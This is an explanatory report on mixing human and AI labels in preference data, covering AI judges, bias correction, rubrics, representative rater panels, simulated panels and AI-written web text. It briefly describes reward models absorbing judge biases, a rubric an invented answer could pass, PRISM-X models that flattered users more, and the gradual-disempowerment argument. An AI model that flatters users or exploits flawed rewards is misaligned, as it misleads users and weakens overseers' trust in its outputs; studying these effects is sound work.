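Routing misses consistent bias. If the judge always favours longer answers, the reward model learns to favour them too, and the affected pairs rank near the top, where people would not normally check them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample from the top, less than 0.1 per cent of the data. That would reveal a judge that was getting the task badly wrong. But if a fault affects one pair in 100, even a random sample of 100 pairs has more than a one-in-three chance of including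 no affected pairs.

One way to avoid the blind spot is to have people label every pair and use the AI judge only to decide how many people see it. For *CropReward* (2026), a project on cropping photographs, AI judges voted five times on each of 106,995 pairs. Two people then assessed a pair if the votes were unanimous, four if there was some disagreement and six if the vote was close. The annotators didn't see the AI votes, and their majority vote decided the label. This saves much less money, since every pair still needs at least two human labels.

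A developer can also test the AI judge before deciding which comparisons to send to people. In a pilot for *VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for video with sound, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60 per cent of 200 pairs of videos that were similar in quality. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be from 53 to 67 per cent, but even 67 per cent is poor. The developers therefore had people label all 9,146 such pairs. They still used Gemini to write detailed assessments, and kept the 4,436 that agreed with the annotators' choices and reasons.

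Another approach chooses the comparisons that would teach the reward model most, whether or not the judge gets them wrong. In the simple reward model that Liu, Shi and Sun use in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, the information in a label is proportional to:

p × (1 − p) × (difference between the answers' features)²

Here p is the chance that a person prefers the first answer. For the same difference in features, a pair is about five times as informative when p is 50 per cent as when it is 95 per cent. Two near-identical answers also have a p of about 50 per cent, but their features hardly differ, so the model learns almost nothing from the label.

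### Measuring and correcting the judge's error

Sometimes a developer needs only an average, such as the mean score people would give a model's answers. People then score a random sample of answers, and an AI judge scores both that sample and a much larger set:

estimate = average AI score on the larger set + average of (human score − AI score) on the sample

If the AI judge's scores average 7.4 on the larger set and people score the sample 0.3 lower than the judge does, the estimate is 7.1. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It removes the judge's average bias, whatever its size, and its precision depends on how much the gap between human and AI scores varies from answer to answer.

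Suppose human scores have a variance of 1, the differences have a variance of 0.25, and the sample contains 400 answers. The correction then has a variance of 0.25/400, or 0.000625. An average of human scores alone would need 1,600 answers to be as precise, because 1/1,600 is also 0.000625.

That fourfold saving requires many AI scores, because their average also has a sampling error. If AI scores also have a variance of 1 and the larger set contains 100,000 answers, the 400 answers scored by both humans and AI give about the same precision as 1,575 human scores alone. With 10,000 answers in the larger set, they match about 1,380 human scores, and with 1,600 answers, only 800.

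The judge must also predict which answers people score highly, though it can't predict random differences between raters. In the earlier example of a biased judge, the human labels had a variance of 1 and the judge's 0.04. If the two vary independently, their differences have a variance of 1.04. The formula still removes the bias, but 400 doubly labelled items give an estimate only as precise as one from about 385 human labels, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge and use the 400 human labels alone.

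Giving the AI scores a weight w avoids this loss:

estimate = human average on the sample + w × (AI average on the larger set − AI average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. With the best weight and unlimited AI labels, the estimate is as precise as one based on 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels.

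This matters for win rates, where each label records only which of two models gave the better answer. If each model wins about half the comparisons according to both people and the judge, ρ equals twice the rate of agreement minus 1:

| How often the judge agrees with a human label | What 400 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 417 |
| 78% | 583 |
| 90% | 1,111 |
| 95% | 2,105 |

Lee and colleagues' AI judge agreed with humans 78 per cent of the time on summaries. At that rate, the AI labels increase the value of the human sample by less than half, a much smaller gain than in the fourfold example.

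The correction can also be wrong if the sample is not random. Suppose the judge overrates answers by 0.5 in the hardest tenth of cases and makes no average error elsewhere. Its overall bias is 0.05, but a sample made up only of hard cases would give an estimate of 0.5. The developer therefore cannot correct an average directly with labels collected by routing, and has to include some easy cases and weight each label according to its chance of selection.

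An AI judge's scores can be correct on average and still be biased for particular kinds of answers. If the judge overrates short answers by 0.2 and underrates long ones by the same amount, the errors may cancel in the average, but a model trained on the scores would still learn to write short answers. The developer would have to measure the error separately for short and long answers, with enough human labels for each. The correction may no longer apply when the model or the judge changes.

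### Using the correction in training

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to direct preference optimisation. They calculate the training penalty using the AI labels on the large dataset. On the human-labelled pairs, they measure how much the penalty changes when AI labels replace human ones, and subtract that change. If a different model wrote the answers in the human-labelled pairs, the method gives more weight to pairs that the current model would be more likely to write than that model was. If both answers in a pair are twice as likely under the current model, the pair counts four times as much.

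The paper's error bound implies that correcting an AI judge that disagrees with people half as often takes only half as many human labels. The bound assumes, among other things, that the human-labelled data covers the kinds of answer the current model writes, since no weighting can recover information about answers that people never saw.

In one experiment, Xia and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They took a full set of labels and reversed 40 per cent of them at random to imitate an AI judge. Training on these labels gave a win rate of 83.9 per cent against the starting model, based on a separate program's scores for how positive each review was. Restoring the original labels for a fifth of the pairs raised the win rate to 93.3 per cent, and training on all the original labels gave 96.1 per cent.

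This is a weak test of bias correction because random reversals, unlike the biases of real judges, don't favour any kind of answer, and because GPT-4o mini supplied the original "human" labels. The comparison left out a model trained only on the fifth of pairs with correct labels, so it doesn't show whether the simulated judge helped. For a simple win rate near 50 per cent, a judge that is wrong 40 per cent of the time makes the fully corrected estimate less precise than the human labels alone.

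When there are very few human labels, the correction may do more harm than good because it is itself so noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that methods which remove the whole bias reach a limit that extra AI labels cannot overcome, except when the judge's labels are perfectly correlated with people's. They therefore remove only part of the bias. With unlimited AI labels, the best share to remove is:

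share = bias² / (bias² + S/n)

Here n is the number of human labels and S is the variance that remains in them after the best use of the judge's labels. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and S is 0.25. With 400 human labels, it is best to remove 80 per cent of the bias. With 25, it is best to remove only 20 per cent. The expected squared error is then 0.002, which is only a little below the 0.0025 for no correction, while a full correction would raise it to 0.01.

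Frankel and colleagues apply this formula to each update of a model's parameters. The judge's true bias is unknown, so the program estimates it during training from the same scarce labels. They report better results than with earlier correction methods, using models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their largest preference experiment used UltraFeedback, which Lambert classes as synthetic, so it provides little evidence of how well the method recovers real people's preferences.

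### Giving the judge human criteria

People can also give the judge model a written rubric describing what to look for. A human comparison covers one pair of answers, but the model can apply the rubric to any number of answers to the same prompt. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers would take 120 comparisons, while the model can score each of the 16 answers separately.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on legal questions. Annotators with legal knowledge write a rubric for each question, using a reference answer, the task's requirements and their own background knowledge. Where no automatic check exists, a model scores the candidate answers against the rubric. The developers then select pairs in which the better answer scores at least 10 per cent higher and ranks in the top half. An annotator checks each pair, including the reasoning in the answers, and the developers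 keep the pair only if the annotator agrees with the model.

That final check removes many bad labels, but it also removes the cases where the expert and the model disagree. The finished test may therefore make automatic scoring look more reliable than it is. A developer who kept the rejected pairs could use them to find missing or badly worded criteria.

Models can write rubrics too. Lambert reproduces a prompt for having a model write between 7 and 20 criteria for a science question, based on the question and a reference answer. Essential, important and optional criteria have positive weights of up to 5, and common mistakes have a weight of −1 or −2. If an answer meets an essential criterion worth 5 and an optional one worth 1, misses an important one worth 3, and makes a mistake worth −2, it scores 4 out of a possible 9.

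When a model writes the rubric, the reference answer may still contain an expert's knowledge, but the model determines which parts of it matter. In *LegalRewardBench*, the legal annotators determine what matters, so they can include a requirement that the reference answer leaves out. Model-written rubrics are cheaper and can cover far more prompts. They are most likely to work well where the reference answer is good and the important points are widely known.

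A rubric can look thorough and still leave out part of the request. In another of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric's ten criteria cover the number of artefacts, their cultures and periods, and the style of the answer, but not whether the artefacts are obscure. Accuracy appears only in a lower-priority criterion about clear communication. An answer about five famous objects could score full marks, and one about invented objects could meet every criterion marked as a hard rule. A model trained on this rubric would not be rewarded for choosing obscure objects.

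Human notes on a few answers can also guide the scoring of new ones. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies how AI assistants handle private information, annotators compare two answers to each prompt. They record which answer they prefer, what each one leaked or wrongly left out, and why. When the model being trained writes new answers to the same prompt, an AI judge reads these notes before comparing the new answers. The notes can identify a detail that matters only in that situation, such as a medical appointment that a colleague shouldn't hear about. For prompts without notes, the developers can use a separate reward model trained on the whole collection of annotations.

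### A developer's mixture in detail

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods to build reward models for Skywork AI. The collection began with 40 million pairs from public datasets, too many for people to check, so annotators verified only a small set, using written guidelines for each kind of task.

The developers then repeated the following process eight times. They tested the current reward model on the human-verified pairs and looked for unverified pairs similar to those it judged wrongly or with low confidence. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each verified pair the model got wrong, up to four if it gave the right answer a probability of 60 per cent, and only one at 90 per cent. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. The AI labels supplied most of the training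 data.

This stage produced about a million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered the remaining data without further human work, and the developers trained on 26 million pairs in all. Their 8-billion-parameter version based on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in their comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. The new dataset was also much larger than earlier ones, so this difference doesn't measure the value of the human labels. Liu and colleagues report that separate tests confirmed that both human annotation and the examples shown to the AI judges were important.

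The "human" labels were also influenced by AI. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult language models, but they were not allowed to rely entirely on a model and were responsible for the final decision. These tools probably helped them catch mistakes they would otherwise have missed, but may also have introduced some of the models' shared errors into the labels meant to correct them.

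### What the industry buys

Leading companies still buy human comparisons but seldom disclose how they combine them with AI labels. NVIDIA's use of both is among the better documented. Lambert reports that its Nemotron Nano 3, Nemotron-Cascade and Llama-Nemotron reasoning models used human preferences collected through the data vendor Scale AI and feedback from language models. NVIDIA has also released human preference data, including HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, which Lambert describes as the largest recent datasets of this kind. But he knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data and explained how they collected it.

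Mixed labelling is also used in commercial work outside chatbots. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an e-commerce system that decides whether a model should label an item directly, reason about it first or leave it to a human reviewer. The company can set a budget for human review and use the reviewers' labels to improve the system. The paper acknowledges that people may be inconsistent on subjective rules, but its evaluation treats the reviewer as correct, so it cannot detect cases where the model was right and the reviewer wrong.

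Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. At $1 to $10 per comparison, that would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. Developers often discard much of the early data while they and the vendor refine the instructions, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

Human preference data also becomes less useful as the model changes, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one. Meta, for example, collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. An AI judge can label a new model's answers immediately, whereas a vendor may need weeks of notice to find people who can assess mathematics or code.

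Vendors' claims about who uses their data are less reliable than developers' own documentation. Lambert reports that some vendors have named companies they never worked with as customers. Even a real purchase doesn't show that the data improved a model, and he thinks developers likely spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches their final models.

Lambert recommends that new projects start with AI feedback and expects larger ones to add human feedback eventually. One possible reason is that human data gives developers finer control over a product's behavior or a model's personality, but he says nobody has studied whether it does.

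## Whose preferences enter training, and why it may matter even if AI predicts them

When hiring raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers favoured candidates who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time. They also wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. In its work on human feedback from the same year, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the two companies were asking raters to do different jobs.

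He calls OpenAI's approach "extension". Raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule any rating they disagree with. Anthropic treats ratings as evidence about things the designers don't know, either facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or opinions, such as whether a community finds a word offensive.

Raters could also have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Its members must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must have agreed to give them this authority.

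These roles call for different methods. Dropping raters who disagree with the designers makes sense under extension, but it would remove the independence that authority requires. If 60 per cent of raters find an answer offensive, a developer using extension can treat the other 40 per cent as noise, whereas a developer studying public opinion has to record the split. Coyne also warns against advertising a system as shaped by independent raters while the designers keep control, because responsibility for harm then appears to shift to the raters, who never had the power to prevent it.

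### One prompt under each role

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who won the 2020 US presidential election. Joe Biden won, whatever a panel of raters thinks, but a developer still has to decide whether the chatbot should say so or decline to take a position. Coyne recommends giving this decision to raters with authority, because it affects democratic debate. Now suppose an AI judge could predict every person's view without error.

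| Role of the raters | What the developer wants from them | What a perfect prediction supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The answer its own staff would choose | The same answer |
| Evidence about facts | Who won | Nothing extra, if the judge already knows the result |
| Evidence about opinions | The share of the public that wants a direct answer | The same share |
| Authority | A decision by a representative group | A forecast of a decision that nobody has made |

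Under extension or evidence, the developer wants information, and an accurate model can supply it as well as a person can. Under authority, the developer needs somebody to decide, and a forecast can't do that, just as an accurate poll can't replace an election. Real panel members can also hear arguments, attach conditions or refuse to take part, and the developer can't change their views by rewriting a prompt.

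People could agree to let a prediction stand in for them, as a shareholder appoints a proxy. The prediction might then carry some authority, but only because they had agreed to it and could withdraw their agreement. They would still be involved in the process, though much less than if they rated answers.

Coyne would limit raters' authority to some questions. He thinks a company may set its chatbot's tone, for instance, and that medical facts call for expertise. He also sees an advantage in extension, because it makes clear that the developer is responsible for the result. The case against replacing people with accurate predictions therefore applies to only some preference data, mainly on questions where reasonable people disagree and the answer affects many people.

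### Influence that depends on being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society through small steps, without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. If AI replaced human thought and work in many areas, it could weaken both people's formal controls over institutions and the informal control they have because institutions need them to take part. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the predicted result as a nearly irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests. It also points out that these accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress.

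Applied to AI development, the argument would be that a developer who needs human ratings and text has to keep some people willing to supply them, and those people can refuse, bargain or complain in public. Once models supply both, the developer can ignore a refusal. People would then have less influence, even if the finished chatbot behaved exactly as before.

Ratings are not the public's only influence on developers. A government can ban a practice, and a customer can switch to a rival, without labelling any data. But customers reward only what they notice, and people affected by a system they don't use have no purchase to withhold. These influences also depend on governments and customers keeping their power, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt they will if AI displaces human work throughout the economy.

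Another reply is that paid raters have very little power to lose. InstructGPT's raters followed instructions, and the company could replace any of them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to give raters a larger role in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, but they concede that participation "remains thin" because raters don't usually share in the benefits or profits. Raters could in theory have organised and bargained, and automation removes that possibility. But preserving their jobs would do little for public influence unless they also had a right to decide something. Three projects have tried to widen who contributes and what they can express.

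### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write the principles for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They could not match for race with the survey company's tools, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

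Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They began with 21 examples from the researchers and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything a constitution could not achieve, such as making the AI report illegal activity.

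A program sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If support is equal in both groups, that requires about 85 per cent in each. A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in the other scores 0.57, so it fails even if the first group is twice as large and 83 per cent of all participants therefore agree with it. The researchers set the threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

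*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that is large and distinctive enough to form its own group, but people scattered across both groups can be outvoted on every statement. The score also favours principles that hardly anyone opposes, so the method offers least on the contested questions where Coyne thinks public authority matters most.

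Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one standard and one public. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of an established test. The models performed about equally well in mathematics, language understanding and helpfulness. Human raters favoured the standard model for harmlessness by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

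When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. On questions of political opinion, the public model declined more often, so its answers resembled those of Americans less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. A developer who trained a model to imitate the public's answers would have missed that the public had asked for an impartial chatbot, not one that shared its opinions.

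The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The two models were experimental, but Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, according to the company's 2024 model card for Claude 3.

### PRISM and its 2026 successor

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected individual ratings instead of agreed rules. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people from 75 countries £9 an hour to talk with 21 language models. Participants often discussed their own values or controversial subjects. They rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and each wrote a short description of how an AI system should behave. The UK and US samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census. All participants spoke English, and the group as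 a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

The dataset links every rating to an anonymous profile and lets later users decide how to combine the ratings. Kirk and colleagues showed how much that decision matters by letting different groups of participants choose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction in the US sample was slightly higher than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose, even though non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a US participant's favourite when it appeared with three others.

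The original project trained no model. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on everyone's ratings together, as well as a version that also learned a separate set of preferences for each person. They invited 530 of the participants back two years later to compare the results. Participants wrote a prompt and chose among four answers without knowing which model had written each one.

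| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on all ratings, with individual preferences | 31.8% |
| Trained on all ratings together | 28.5% |
| Original Llama model | 22.0% |
| Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings, so a varied group of raters did not prevent the model from pleasing individuals. But the fine-tuned models also wrote longer answers, flattered users more and did more to build a personal connection, and participants tended to rate answers with these traits higher. Participants also said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the individually trained model than for the original, so customers might also push a developer toward these traits. A wider range of raters does not remove the bias that comes from asking for quick reactions.

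These were research models, and neither paper reports that a developer used PRISM in a commercial product. Researchers at Meta did use its prompts in their own experiments.

### Meta's Community Alignment dataset

Even a representative group can choose only among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others would prefer a secular one, but the model may write only secular replies.

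To find out how common this problem is, the Meta researchers commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that expressed different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. Nearly all the English answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy. The models' English answers matched only 41 per cent of people's positions. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. Asking it to write four answers together that represented diverse values raised this to 60 per cent.

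The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They paid participants between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so a developer can see how opinions differ before deciding whether to follow the majority, balance several groups or adapt to each user.

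In experiments, models trained to express a particular value usually did little better than the original model when the answers they were trained on were similar. With varied answers, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. This shows that the range of answers matters, but not how the choices in Community Alignment would change a model, because GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and judged the results, and the prompts came from PRISM. Meta released the Community Alignment dataset publicly, but the paper does not report using it in a product.

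### Simulated panels

A simulated panel is a cheaper way to consult a varied population. A developer gives a language model descriptions of many people and asks it to answer as each of them would. If this worked well, the developer could use the panel wherever ratings serve as evidence of people's opinions.

Kirk and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-4o play each participant in *PRISM-X*, using that person's demographic details and statements about their values. The simulated panel ranked the four models in the same order as the real one. It was much worse at predicting individuals:

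| Method | How often it identified a person's favourite model |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations in the person's role | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's real conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings, compared with their ranking | 68.8% |

As the last row shows, people agreed with themselves far more than the simulation agreed with them. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first in its prompt as best 44.9 per cent of the time, and the one listed last only 7.2 per cent. The simulated users also preferred safe subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while real users brought up abortion, immigration and the Israel–Palestine conflict. GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers used simple descriptions, so simulation may be able to do better than these figures.

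Results from ordinary surveys are similar. *SocioBench* (2025) reports that models generally predicted 30 to 40 per cent of individuals' answers correctly, and were usually less accurate for Africans than for Europeans or North Americans. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), accuracy was only slightly better than chance. *SimBench* (2025) found that simulating specific groups was harder than simulating a general population. Scores fell by about 10 points when people were grouped by religious practice and 5 when they were grouped by political views, but only 1 when they were grouped by gender. These comparisons used the questions on which groups disagreed most, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

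*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) tested four models against real answers to US and international surveys. All four greatly overstated how well a person's identity predicts their attitudes. A simulated panel may therefore leave out people who disagree with most of their own group.

This error can change a decision without changing average support. Suppose 88 per cent of one group and 84 per cent of another, equally large group support a proposed principle. Its score under the method used for the public constitution is 0.74, so it passes. If a simulation exaggerates the 4-point gap to 28 points, with 100 and 72 per cent in support, overall support is still 86 per cent, but the score falls to 0.72, just below the threshold of 0.723, and the principle fails.

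In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated respondents came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys and has a commercial interest in the answer, but the pattern is plausible because a model can learn the results of frequent polls from its training text. Developers would rarely find such polls on how a chatbot should handle an unfamiliar situation.

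Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, says studies have found that AI-generated estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites Pew's 30 September 2026 report, "Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really".

More detailed information about each person may improve simulations. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites Park and colleagues, who claim in the title of their paper that "rich self-reports" make simulations more accurate and less distorted. But people have to provide those reports first, and someone has to update them as people's views change. Such a simulation uses what people have said about themselves to answer new questions, so it reduces human input without removing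 it.

Pew accepts that AI may become better at imitating people's answers, but says the point of polling is to ask real people. That principle may matter less than accuracy to a developer who only wants to estimate public opinion. A developer who has promised to let the public decide could still use a simulated panel to find confusing wording in proposed rules before a real panel votes on them. The real panel would also need to be able to add rules that the simulation had not suggested.

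## Keeping human-written data available and identifiable

A developer who wants human writing or judgements has to find them and tell them apart from a model's output. Both have become harder since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of what people now publish contains AI-generated text, and some people paid to write or judge answers have a chatbot do the work.

### How much of the web models have written

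Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots of the web made between January 2021 and July 2026. They used a detector called Open Pangram to score each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 per cent of pages scored at least 0.2, the threshold the researchers used.

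Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35 per cent. Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date in their code and that these are not a random sample. In 2026 the share was about 9 per cent for .com addresses, 5 per cent for .org and 1 per cent for .edu and .gov.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English websites in the Internet Archive from 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. They took the oldest archived copy of each page and ran a detector on its longest paragraph. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35 per cent of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

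The match between the two 35 per cent figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies used detectors made by Pangram, and a fault common to its products would affect both. The samples also differ, since one study covers sites that were new in mid-2025 and the other covers dated pages from the whole period since ChatGPT's release.

The definition of AI-generated text makes an even larger difference. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) cites a study by the company Graphite Growth, which suggested that AI produced as many online articles as people did. ITPro's *What is model collapse* cites a 2025 study by another company, Ahrefs, which classed only 2.5 per cent of 900,000 English pages as purely AI-generated but 71.7 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing. Many of the mixed pages may still be useful as human text, because someone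 who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph usually keeps their own facts and argument.

### How reliable the detectors are

Pages from before ChatGPT are a good test for false alarms, because people wrote nearly all of them. Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of these pages, and Pangram's commercial model flagged very few. If Open Pangram wrongly flags 1 per cent of human pages and misses no AI pages, the true share of AI pages in July 2026 was about 9 per cent, not the 10 per cent it flagged.

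Missed AI text is harder to measure, because nobody knows which recent pages a model wrote. Pew compared the two Pangram models on 62,370 pages and found that they agreed on 96 per cent. Much of that agreement is on pages that are plainly human. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The result was 0.61. If both models flagged the same number of pages, each flagged about 5 per cent of them, and the other model also flagged a little under two thirds of those. The detectors are therefore much better at estimating a total than at judging a single page.

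Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors before choosing Pangram's. It made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested only 20 human and 20 AI texts in each length range. A detector that gets 20 out of 20 right could still have a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent. The other three had clearer faults. Binoculars, for example, caught 11.4 percentage points fewer AI texts when the text was embedded in a web page's code.

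Pangram's detector failed to recognise text from two old OpenAI base models, which had learned only to continue text. It may therefore be detecting the style that models acquire when developers train them as assistants. It could also miss text from other base models, or from a future assistant with a different style.

Word counts support the upward trend without relying on a detector. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between early 2023 and 2026, and sentences built like "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as frequent. But people pick up phrases from what they read, so these counts cannot measure what share of pages AI wrote.

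AI-written pages also differ from human ones in ways that matter for training. Dolezal and colleagues found that the AI-written pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and its rate of factual errors, but with only 33 months to compare, they could have missed a modest link.

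### When public human text might run out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the supply of public human text with the growth of training datasets. They work with Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each and about four bytes per token:

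250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

A simulation that accounted for the uncertainty in each number gave a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10 to 40 per cent of web text is good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly can have the same effect as up to five times as much text. After both adjustments, they estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

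The largest training datasets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion around 2028. The researchers gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. It would happen sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text, which makes the finished models cheaper to run.

Running out in this sense means that a single training run uses the entire stock. Later models can still train on the same text, but the dataset can no longer grow. Many developers are far from this point. Olmo 3's main run used 5.9 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 2 per cent of the estimated stock.

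In 2022 the same group forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than collections of books and papers, and that models could learn from the same text several times.

Epoch AI's later statements on timing differ slightly. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, describes exhaustion before 2027 as plausible, while Epoch AI's summary of the report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, puts it in 2027 at the earliest. The group's view of the consequences has changed more. Fortune (2024) quoted Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, as saying that there was "a serious bottleneck", but by the 2025 report, Epoch AI expected synthetic data, images and video to supply enough material until 2030.

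Some researchers treat the forecast as if it had already come true. Marchi and colleagues write in their abstract that high-quality human data "has been exhausted", but in their introduction they refer only to projections that it soon will be.

People are still writing new text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that they uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of it in 2024. The estimate includes text outside the public web, such as private messages, which developers can't easily use for legal reasons and because rival companies hold it.

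### Fewer public answers, and raters who use chatbots

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, shows how people can almost stop adding to a public source. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports that users asked about 207,000 questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026, a fall of more than 99 per cent. These figures come from the site's own database, so they are more certain than any estimate of AI authorship.

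The cause of the decline is less certain. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* uses a separate official count and notes that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, so chatbots cannot have started the decline, though they may well have accelerated it. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead still writes a question, but the chatbot's company keeps it, and no other programmer writes an answer that a future model could learn from.

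Text that people are paid to write may also come from a language model. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a classifier to recognise AI summaries. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. In a later study the rate was about 30 per cent, and they halved it by asking workers not to use one and by making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste.

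Both studies involved writing, which takes effort and leaves text to examine, but a preference label may be a single letter. If a rater pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its choice, a text detector won't work. The buyer of the labels has to rely on indirect signs, such as how long the rater spent or whether the rater gives sensible reasons when asked.

AI labels mistaken for human ones do the most harm when a developer uses human labels to correct an AI judge. If the judge has a bias of 0.15 and 30 per cent of the supposedly human labels come from that same judge, the measured bias is only 0.105. A correction based on that measurement leaves a bias of 0.045, and collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't reduce it.

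### Archives of older text

The simplest way to be sure that people wrote a text is to use a copy that an archive saved before chatbots were common. Common Crawl has snapshots going back to 2008. The archive's record of when it saved a page is much better evidence of its age than the date printed on the page, which the site's owner can change. Older collections contain some machine-made text, such as spam and automatic translations, but very little that resembles a modern chatbot's writing.

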